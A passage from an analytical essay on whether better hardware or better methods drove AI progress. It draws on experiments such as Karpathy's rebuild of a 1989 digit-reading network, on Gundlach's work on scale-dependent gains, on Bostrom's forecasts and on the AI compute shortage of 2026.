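Fichte and his colleagues concluded that better methods had mattered at least as much as better machines. The bottom right corner of the table is more surprising. On average, the old programs solved 53 problems on the old computer. New programs alone added 41 to that and a new computer alone added 27, but the two together added 138. Half of the improvement therefore appears only when both change, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused it. (The exact half means little, because some problems are vastly harder than others.)

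The individual programs also differ a lot in how much they gain from a faster machine. Twenty years of hardware progress let the oldest one, Grasp, solve only three more problems, as Lighthill would have predicted. Siege, written seven years later for the same task, went from solving 37 problems to solving 93.

### Reading digits in 1989

Both examples so far are searches, but learning matters more to modern AI. The best experiment on learning starts from a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. The network had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a Sun-4, a workstation of about 10 MIPS.

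In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the network on his laptop, where the same training took 90 seconds. The original images no longer exist, so he shrank pictures from a later collection. His copy misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original network in 1989. He then added methods that researchers had found since 1989, while keeping the network's size fixed.

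| Version of the network | Mistakes in 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| with a newer way of scoring its answers | 87 |
| and a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| and training images shifted by a pixel at random | 43 |
| and simpler units, some of them switched off at random during training | 32 |
| and seven times as many training images | 24 |

LeCun's workstation could have handled all the runs in the first five rows. The longest would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, and the finished network would have read digits as fast as the original. So there was an overhang in 1989, and better methods could have cut the number of mistakes by about 60%. Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. He tried a miniature version of a more recent design and could not get it to match the old one. He thought that going much further would have required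 a bigger network, and so a bigger computer.

His results count against the hardware explanation in one respect. A PDP-10 was about a tenth as fast as LeCun's workstation, so it could have trained the 1989 network in about a month. Researchers in the mid-1970s could have built a program that learned to read digits if they had known about backpropagation and collected the images.

The experiment also shows how slow machines delay research. Karpathy could test an idea in a few minutes. On the Sun, the runs in the first five rows would have taken about four weeks, and that counts only the changes he kept. A hundred passes through the larger set of images would have taken about three months. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy credited much of the later progress in computer vision to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, because the methods had changed so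 little since LeCun's.

### Language models on antique machines

Today's language models use a neural-network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates for each token how much weight to give each of the others. Hobbyists have run transformers on some very old computers.

In the most impressive example, *ATTN/11*, a programmer who publishes as dbrll trained a transformer from scratch on a real PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer, with 32 kilobytes of memory. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reported on the project in March. The transformer has 1,216 weights and only reverses rows of eight digits. This is harder than it sounds, because the network has to learn that whatever digit comes first belongs last. After 350 training steps, which took five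 and a half minutes, it got every test row right.

His first version, in the programming language Fortran, would have needed about six and a half hours. He cut most of that time by manually setting a different learning rate for each part of the network, writing in the machine's assembly language, and looking up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. A good programmer in 1975 could have used all of these tricks. But before he used the old computer, he had worked out the arithmetic on a modern one with the help of AI tools.

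Other hobbyists have trained networks elsewhere and used old machines only to run them. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes tests on a second-hand PC with a Pentium II chip and 128 megabytes of memory. Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives the chip's speed as 350 MHz, or 350 million clock ticks a second. According to AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026), another project put a transformer on a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer.

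| Computer | Weights in the network | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, 1 MHz | 25,000 | 60 seconds per token |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 260,000 | 39 tokens per second |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 15 million | 1 token per second |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz | 1 billion | 108 seconds per token (estimated) |

The network with 260,000 weights can produce a simple story. The one with a billion weights doesn't fit in the PC's memory, so EXO Labs estimated its speed from a part that did fit and from the speed of the disk.

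### A language model at 1 MIPS

A transformer does about two operations per weight for each token it produces, one multiplication and one addition. This makes it easy to work out how a larger model would have fared on a typical AI computer of the 1970s. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights:

- 1.5 × 10^9 weights × 2 = 3 × 10^9 operations per token
- 3 × 10^9 operations ÷ 10^6 operations per second = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes per token

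A sentence of 20 tokens would take about 17 hours. Even at half a byte each, the weights would need at least 750 times as much memory as the machine had, so the program would have to fetch nearly all of them from disks or tapes for every token.

Fifty minutes is optimistic, because real programs fall well short of the ideal speed, as the hobbyists' results show. The Pentium II completed only one useful operation for every 11 to 19 ticks of its clock. By the rule behind the fifty-minute estimate, a model with 25,000 weights should take a twentieth of a second per token at 1 MIPS, but the Commodore 64 took 60 seconds. That comparison is unfair, because the Commodore's chip is slower than a PDP-10 and can multiply only by repeated addition.

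Running GPT-2 would have been absurdly slow, then, but just about imaginable. Training it would not. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which a computer doing a million a second would finish in 63 million years. Methods have improved a great deal since 2019, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the resulting fall in the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text at 700-fold. With that saving:

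- 2 × 10^21 FLOP ÷ 700 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP
- 3 × 10^18 FLOP ÷ 10^6 per second ≈ 3 × 10^12 seconds, or about 90,000 years

A Cray-1 would still have needed about 600 years, and GPT-2 was far from human level: it wrote fluent paragraphs but soon strayed from the subject. Even the 700-fold saving is probably too high an estimate, because some of the new methods help much less when computing power is scarce.

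### Improvements that need large computers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, discovered this while trying to work out which inventions accounted for a well-known estimate. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues had analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later used test scores instead and estimated even faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier work.

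They started with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement from a system to measure how much worse it gets. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older ones. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, came to a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate results would have given 21.7. Adding rough figures from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of 290 unexplained.

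Their explanation is that some improvements help more on larger computers. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of many sizes. Researchers mostly used LSTMs for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. In this comparison, Gundlach's group ran LSTMs as the old method on modern chips.

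They measured each network's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they set that part at 1.9. The rest shrinks as training compute *C*, in FLOP, increases:

- transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^−0.093
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is a scale-dependent gain, meaning that it grows with the compute used. Ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss for a transformer and about 14% for an LSTM, and this difference compounds with each further tenfold increase. At about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss. The factor was 29 at a stricter target and about 77 at the amounts of compute typical in 2017.

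Most of the newer components gave gains that depended little on scale. When the group took a transformer and undid four changes that researchers had made since 2017, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as before. The one other scale-dependent gain they identified came from a better way to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI had recommended in 2020 that most of any increase should go into the size of the network. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of text should grow just as fast as the network, and that following the earlier advice became less efficient as budgets increased.

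Gundlach's group then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model of 2023. At that budget, they estimated a gain of 352 times from switching from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and training text, and about 2.6 times from everything else, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, so that the factors add. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

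The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The transformers tested had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the final experiments took eight V100 chips three days. The 2023 budget is about a million times larger than the budgets at the start of the curves. Even with the curves pinned to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, changing the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs, so someone might also find settings that improve their performance. The widening gap within the measured range is much more certain than the extrapolated figure.

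A 1 MIPS computer in the 1970s would have needed 32 years for 10^15 FLOP, the budget at which the transformer's advantage was a factor of eight. If the two curves held at still smaller budgets, they would cross at around 10^13 FLOP, about four months of work for such a machine, and the LSTM would be slightly better below that point. This extrapolation is as risky as the one to larger budgets, and networks that small would learn hardly anything about language anyway. But it suggests that knowing the transformer's design in 1975 would have brought no benefit on a language task.

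### Was McCarthy right about the old machines?

Chess is the best evidence for McCarthy's view. Better programs cut the computing power needed to play like Kasparov by a factor of tens of thousands. But McCarthy's position requires a cut by a factor of about a hundred million, for a much broader ability than chess.

For the methods that have produced general-purpose AI, he was wrong by a wide margin. Even after the 700-fold saving since 2019, they need far more training than any computer of the period could have done in a human lifetime. Researchers could have trained small networks for small tasks, such as reading digits, and it was a real loss that they didn't.

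None of this rules out an undiscovered method, such as the handwritten program McCarthy hoped for, which would need no training. Nobody has found one in fifty years, which is some evidence that none exists, but weaker evidence than it seems, because few researchers since the 1980s have had reason to look for intelligence that could run on a PDP-10.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle for him than speed. A megabyte would allow little more than one byte for each of the 800,000 lasting memories in Minsky's estimate, with no room left for the program. Disks could have held more, but they were slow to read. So premise 3 still holds in its weaker form, which is that human-level AI on those machines was very unlikely. The experiments make it look somewhat less likely than the comparison with the brain did.

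### One cause or two

Scale-dependent gains make premise 4 harder to judge, because the credit that each factor gets depends on the order in which one changes them. Suppose that a researcher starts with an LSTM trained on 10^15 FLOP and ends with a modern transformer trained on 1.3 × 10^22. An LSTM would need about 44 billion times the original compute to match the final result, if the curves hold that far. The researcher can get there by two routes:

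| Order of the changes | Credit to the method | Credit to the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Method first, then hardware | about 8 × | about 5.5 billion × |
| Hardware first, then method | about 3,360 × | about 13 million × |

Both routes have the same start and finish, and the two factors in each row have the same product. But the transformer would look like a minor improvement to a historian who followed the first route and a revolution to one who followed the second. In the experiment by Fichte and his colleagues, half of the logic programs' gain likewise appeared only when both the program and the computer were new.

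Even the speed of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach's group imagined a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The methods seem to get 63% better every year when measured against LSTMs. Measured against ordinary transformers of the same date, they don't improve, because their advantage stays at a factor of about two. The yearly gain over LSTMs looks like progress in software, but it comes entirely from larger computers.

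Small computers also make some good ideas hard to recognise. An improvement worth a factor of 300 on a large computer may be worth almost nothing on a small one, and a sensible researcher who tries it there will drop it. Gundlach and his colleagues point out that some methods might even do harm at small scale and help at large scale. In that case a shortage of hardware causes a shortage of ideas, and people looking back at the period will find, as McCarthy did, that the ideas were missing, without seeing why.

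How well a method works also depends on the hardware. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. Chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel are therefore much more useful for a transformer than for an LSTM. This is one of the transformer's main attractions, and a count of FLOP doesn't capture it. Early neural networks were even more closely tied to their machines. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalled that the weights of Rosenblatt's perceptron were motorised dials, and called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware".

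Faster computers are of little use without a method that can exploit them. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in 2024, Karpathy wrote that if someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger in about 2011, he wasn't sure what he would have used it for. Progress seemed to depend on better ideas. After GPT-3 showed in 2020 that one kind of network got better at many tasks as it grew, he knew exactly what he would do with the bigger computer, and he would then ask for another. By his own account, Moravec already knew in 1976 how he would use more computing power for vision, but most of his colleagues had no such use for it.

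## What followed when the hardware arrived

Bostrom added postscripts to his paper as faster hardware arrived. In August 2000 he thought hardware was running slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM expected to finish a computer of more than 10^15 ops around 2005. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached only about a quarter of that speed, though this was enough to pass the low estimate for the brain. He also noted that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. In March 2008 he saw somewhat more interest in the subject, but still no major breakthrough.

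The early evidence therefore went against the strong conclusion. Anyone who expected 10^14 ops to bring success promptly would have been disappointed in 2008 and again in 2011. AI took off soon afterwards, but it is not obvious how much of that was due to the hardware.

### From AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million labelled examples. In that year's ImageNet contest, its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The transformer, a new neural network design, followed in 2017, and OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks, such as translation or simple arithmetic, after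 a few examples in its instructions and without special training.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of hundreds of AI systems. The last column of the table gives Epoch's figures divided by the speed of Blue Gene/L.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Blue Gene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 30 minutes |
| First transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 8 hours |
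| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 38 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,600 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 61,000 years |

Real training runs often reach only about a third of a computer's top speed, so actual training times would be longer. Even so, the best hardware of 2005 was more than fast enough to train AlexNet and the first transformer, though far too slow for GPT-3. GNMT, a translation system that Google had introduced the year before the transformer, used about 900 times as much training compute, so the transformer was not an advance in scale.

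The companies with the strongest models no longer publish such figures. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest training run it knows of. Two discussions on the forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI* and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimate that the strongest models of 2026 took around 10^27 FLOP to train, partly by guessing which chips they run on. Estimates like these can be far off. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017. Epoch AI's current figures for the same two systems put the growth at about 1,400-fold.

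The latest models' abilities are easier to establish. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model introduced in 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. It also reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software. According to the announcement, the model had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. These tests don't cover everything people can do, such as working with their hands, but the breakthrough that Bostrom could not find in 2008 has clearly come.

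*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010 and about every six months after that. The pre-2010 trend rests on only 19 systems. On Epoch AI's longer list, a 1960 version of Rosenblatt's perceptron took 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP to train, and no later system with a figure took more until 1987. This is some evidence for premise 2, the standstill at 10^6 ops, from a source other than Moravec, but it isn't strong because few people trained neural networks in those years.

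### How Bostrom's forecasts turned out

Supercomputers passed both of Bostrom's hardware estimates within the date ranges he gave. He allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to get machines of the same speed, which was about right. In 2016, eleven years after Blue Gene/L, Google used 800 chips for a single project, with a combined speed well above 10^14 ops. The lag was shorter for the high estimate. By the figures in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Google trained its chatbot Meena on the equivalent of 512 processor boards, each capable of 4.2 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^17 in total. Google published Meena in January 2020, about two years after the first supercomputer reached 10^17.

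He was wrong to guess that neuroscience would supply the method by about 2012. A breakthrough did come that year, with AlexNet, but it owed little to recent neuroscience. AlexNet was an enlarged descendant of LeCun's 1989 digit reader, and it learned by backpropagation.

Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rises dramatically with size. He thought Hebbian learning might scale better. This rule, which is closer to biology, strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together.

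Training time does rise steeply. It takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so ten times as many weights and ten times as much text take a hundred times as much compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

But the method kept working as networks grew, and companies were willing to pay for the compute. Bostrom's other objection was that backpropagation requires a measure of how far every output is from the right answer. He could not see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Ordinary text provides it, because when a network predicts the next word of a document, the training program can compare the prediction with the word that follows.

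Bostrom therefore underestimated how much hardware alone would achieve. He expected powerful computers to need a new learning method from biology, but a method already well known in 1986 was enough for AlexNet and GPT-3. He was closer to the truth about structure when he argued that an artificial brain might need only a simple initial design, because the human cortex is much the same all over and evolution had too little time to build in anything very complicated. A transformer has a similarly simple design, a stack of nearly identical layers.

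### Three explanations of the delay

AlexNet came seven years after Blue Gene/L, and GPT-3 came fifteen years after it. AI researchers may have been unable to afford fast enough computers in the meantime, or they may have needed ideas that had nothing to do with hardware. It is also possible that cheap hardware allowed them to find the ideas.

If price was the problem, the strong conclusion needs only a small correction, because success would follow once researchers can afford the hardware. If the ideas did not depend on hardware, the conclusion fails, because they might as easily have come in 1990 as in 2060. If cheap hardware helps people find ideas, success should follow, but after a delay that nobody can calculate from the brain's computing power.

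Price mattered, since Blue Gene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory and most AI researchers in 2005 worked on ordinary computers. Those computers were also poorly suited to neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses neural networks as its main example of an idea that lost out for decades because it did not suit the available machines. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of these multiplications can run at once. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely in sequence and fetches its data through a single narrow channel, so it wastes much of its speed on such work.

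Engineers did build specialised computers in the 1980s, but mostly for the logic languages used in expert systems. Chips for neural networks followed in the 1990s and soon disappeared, because they had no mass market to pay for their development. Computer games eventually created a mass market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw game scenes. GPUs are also good at the arithmetic used in neural networks, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. Earlier researchers had therefore lacked suitable chips as well as raw speed.

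This kind of luck may still shape the field. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips now suit transformers so well that researchers may neglect rivals such as text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage and then refine it.

But price cannot be the whole explanation, because some AI researchers already had plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's list includes two language models that Google trained in 2007, on 400 and 1,500 processors, and each took more compute than AlexNet. They counted how often short sequences of words occur, and they led to nothing like GPT-3. The famous 1986 demonstration of backpropagation, also on the list, is even harder to reconcile with a pure hardware explanation, because a PDP-10 could have run it in 1975. It took about 6.7 × 10^8 FLOP, or about eleven minutes at a million operations a second.

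Ideas also kept improving after 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become only about 11 times faster in that time. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22. But both measurements begin in 2012, when cheap GPUs were already available, so they can't show that people would have had the same ideas without that hardware.

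The timing suggests that deep networks would not have succeeded without GPUs. They had attracted little interest for two decades, and then several groups succeeded with them within a few years of each other, all using GPUs. A Stanford group trained networks on GPUs in 2009, IDSIA in Switzerland used four GPUs to recognise digits and traffic signs in 2011, and AlexNet followed in 2012. A common cause is more likely than coincidence, but GPUs were not the only change, because large collections of labelled photographs appeared in the same period.

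AlexNet also shows why the price of computing mattered more than any threshold. It trained in five to six days on two gaming chips, at about 10^12 useful operations a second, a hundredth of the low estimate for the brain. A graduate student could afford to run such an experiment, change something and run it again. Moravec had argued in 1976 that being able to try clumsy designs in this way was valuable.

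The evidence therefore points to different causes at different times. Until 2012, cheap hardware probably helped mainly by letting people discover which ideas worked. After 2017, AI mostly lacked scale, because OpenAI had a suitable method and GPT-3 needed about 40,000 times the training compute of the first transformer. Nobody can test this historical judgement directly, and Hooker herself warned that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But neither turning point came when computers matched the brain's speed. The 2012 success came on a much slower machine, and the 2020 success needed far more total computation than Bostrom's thresholds would suggest.

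### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew a general rule from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, and by a large margin. Human knowledge helps at once, so researchers put it into their programs and plan as if computers will stay as they are. But computers improve a great deal in little more time than a typical research project takes, and the methods that benefit most are search and learning.

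Samuel Albanie, who worked on computer vision at Oxford, recalls in *Reflections on 2025* that he spent months on clever designs for his networks before a simple system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. He later found the same theory in Moravec's 1976 essay.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He says that in a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. If so, the better approach could already win on the slow machines of the time, and hardware was not holding back every part of AI equally.

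The four examples are all successes, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Sutton does not count the fields that failed to advance when computers became much faster. He also says that the handmade methods turned out to be a waste of time when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", a condition that people often leave out when they cite him. The bitter lesson is good advice about what kind of method to look for, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find one, so it does not establish the strong conclusion.

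Hooker later replied directly to Sutton in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She agreed that making a model bigger had been the safest way to improve it, but noted that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many weights. She attributed the smaller models' gains to cleaner training data and better training methods.

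These comparisons are correct, but the number of weights is a poor measure of the computation used to train a model. Llama-3 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from 3.5 trillion. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so Llama-3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon, though it has only about a twentieth as many weights. It still used much less compute, and Sutton's rule doesn't explain why.

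Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argued that the known scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text, not how well it does useful tasks. She expected future progress to come from other sources, such as letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers had already begun to do this in 2024 with the release of the first "reasoning models", which learn by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, so the speedup may be smaller elsewhere.

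Two models trained with similar amounts of computation give an idea of how much other improvements matter. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model released seven months later, took about 3.4 × 10^25. On Epoch AI's capability index, which sets GPT-5 at 150, Llama scored 128 and Claude scored 142. The estimate for Claude could be off by a factor of three, but a larger training run is unlikely to explain most of the difference in scores. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 had learned from more data than any model before it, yet was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

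Hooker was right that better methods could replace a great deal of training compute. But a reasoning model does much more computation for each answer, so it also fits Sutton's rule that the winning methods are those that can use more computation. Almost any success would fit this rule, though, because people can choose what counts as scaling after they see the result. Beren (2026) points out in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that "scaling" has meant in turn more weights, more compute, more or better data, more trial-and-error training and longer reasoning.

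### Where the missing knowledge came from

The same history helps to settle some older disputes. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that programs of the 1980s lacked common sense, but wrong that people would have to type it in. Language models picked up most of it from text. This was impossible at any price in 1984, since training GPT-3 would have taken almost four decades even on Blue Gene/L, a computer from 2005. The shortage of knowledge was therefore largely a shortage of training compute, though there was also no worldwide web to copy the text from. It conflicts with the hardware explanation much less than it seemed to.

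Lighthill's combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, but learning could reduce it. A Go player has about 250 possible moves in a typical position, so blind search soon becomes hopeless. DeepMind's AlphaGo program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves were worth considering and how to judge who was ahead without playing the game to its end. Epoch AI estimates that training that version took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which would take a 1 MIPS computer about 60 million years. Lighthill was right that extra speed would add little to the search methods of 1973, but it also made this kind of learning possible.

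McCarthy was right that the field needed new ideas, but it needed different ones from those he was looking for. He wanted a language for writing down everyday facts, and nobody found a satisfactory one. Neural networks instead store what they learn in billions of weights, in a form that people find very hard to read.

Dreyfus has the best claim to have been right about the methods, since the systems that got far with ordinary language and perception were not made of explicit rules. But these systems, neural networks that slightly resemble the brain, run as programs on digital chips and did not need the entirely different kind of computer he expected. The chips did have to become faster, cheaper and better at doing many things at once.

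## Whether hardware is the binding constraint in 2026

The leading AI companies of 2026 have thousands of times the computing power of Bostrom's high estimate for the brain, and their executives still complain that it is not enough. This shortage differs from the one Bostrom described. If he was right, nothing researchers did in the 1970s could have made up for their weak computers, whereas AI companies in 2026 already make fast progress and want more chips to do more.

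Whether this milder shortage holds AI back depends on what else is scarce. The **binding constraint** on progress is the input that would speed progress up most if there were a little more of it and the other inputs stayed the same. That input could be chips, good researchers or suitable data.

The answer may also depend on what the chips are for. AI companies use them to run finished models for customers, to train new models and to try out ideas. Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* cites an Epoch AI estimate that roughly a quarter of OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went on serving users. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Based on these two estimates, experiments made up about two-thirds of the total and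 final training runs less than a tenth. Patel thinks the share for serving users has since risen to half or more.

### Serving users

Customers noticed the shortage in the spring of 2026. Anthropic began to limit access to its tools at busy times in March, and by April its service was failing for around 30 minutes a day, according to the Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free computing power for other products. Demand had risen very quickly, with use of the service OpenAI sells mainly to businesses growing from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

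In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, though that capacity was also growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimated that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much AI agent work as a year earlier, although their raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold.

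Rental prices for Nvidia's chips also point to a shortage. The last row of the table comes from the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and the other rows come from its two earlier reports.

| Chip | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, the most advanced type | two months to spring 2026 | up 48%, from $2.75 to $4.08 |
| H100 | November 2025 to spring 2026 | up about 30% |
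| H100, on a one-year contract | a year, ending in the second half of 2026 | up 60% |

The H100 came out in 2022, and a four-year-old chip would normally be losing value. Companies that need many chips in one place pay even more. Google reportedly rents 110,000 recent Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $900 million a month. That is roughly $11 an hour per chip, which Patel estimates is about twice the spot price.

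Hardware is the binding constraint on serving users. Anthropic and OpenAI could immediately sell more use of their models if they had more chips. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was giving up projects for lack of compute. But this commercial shortage slows research only indirectly, by drawing chips away from it and limiting the income that pays for more chips.

### Why supply is slow to catch up

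The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That growth may soon slow. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, growth in the total will gradually fall to match it. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than the industry's, at around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. This can't continue indefinitely, because a company can only outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

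The shortage has more to do with the years it takes to build chip factories and power lines than with a lack of money. The biggest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Alphabet alone expects to spend up to $200 billion in 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that customers were still asking for more. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, also blamed limited electricity supply, grid constraints and a shortage of memory chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Local protests and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data centre projects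 in 2025, by one count.

Finance could still become a limit. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle together borrowed more than $100 billion in the first four months of 2026. Smaller companies often have to commit for several years and pay up to 30% in advance, so a start-up that overestimates its demand may go bankrupt.

Better AI could make the shortage worse. Patel calculates that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times its spot price. The price would fall as more chips did this work, but Patel is right that an improvement in software raises the value of every chip that can run it. Progress in methods can therefore increase the demand for hardware.

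### Training and experiments

Training was already competing with other uses for chips in 2025. Transformer reported You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, had taken roughly a hundred times as much computation with each new GPT model. Continuing the pattern would have meant about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, enough to occupy around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. That would have been "pretty irresponsible", in You's view, because the company needed the chips for users and experiments.

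OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It could have carried out a larger run, but the chips were more useful elsewhere, partly because researchers had found ways to improve a model with less compute. So training compute was scarce in 2025, but the scarcity did not stop progress.

Whether hardware limits experiments is harder to judge from outside. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Less than two years later it cut his team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, sometimes bypasses the formal process to move chips to projects he thinks important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated that long-term research got so few chips.

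These stories, all from the Hindustan Times report on the hunt for computing power, show that researchers at Google want more compute for experiments, but not how much faster the company would progress if they got it. Teams in any large organisation compete for resources, and they would do so even if good ideas were scarcer than compute.

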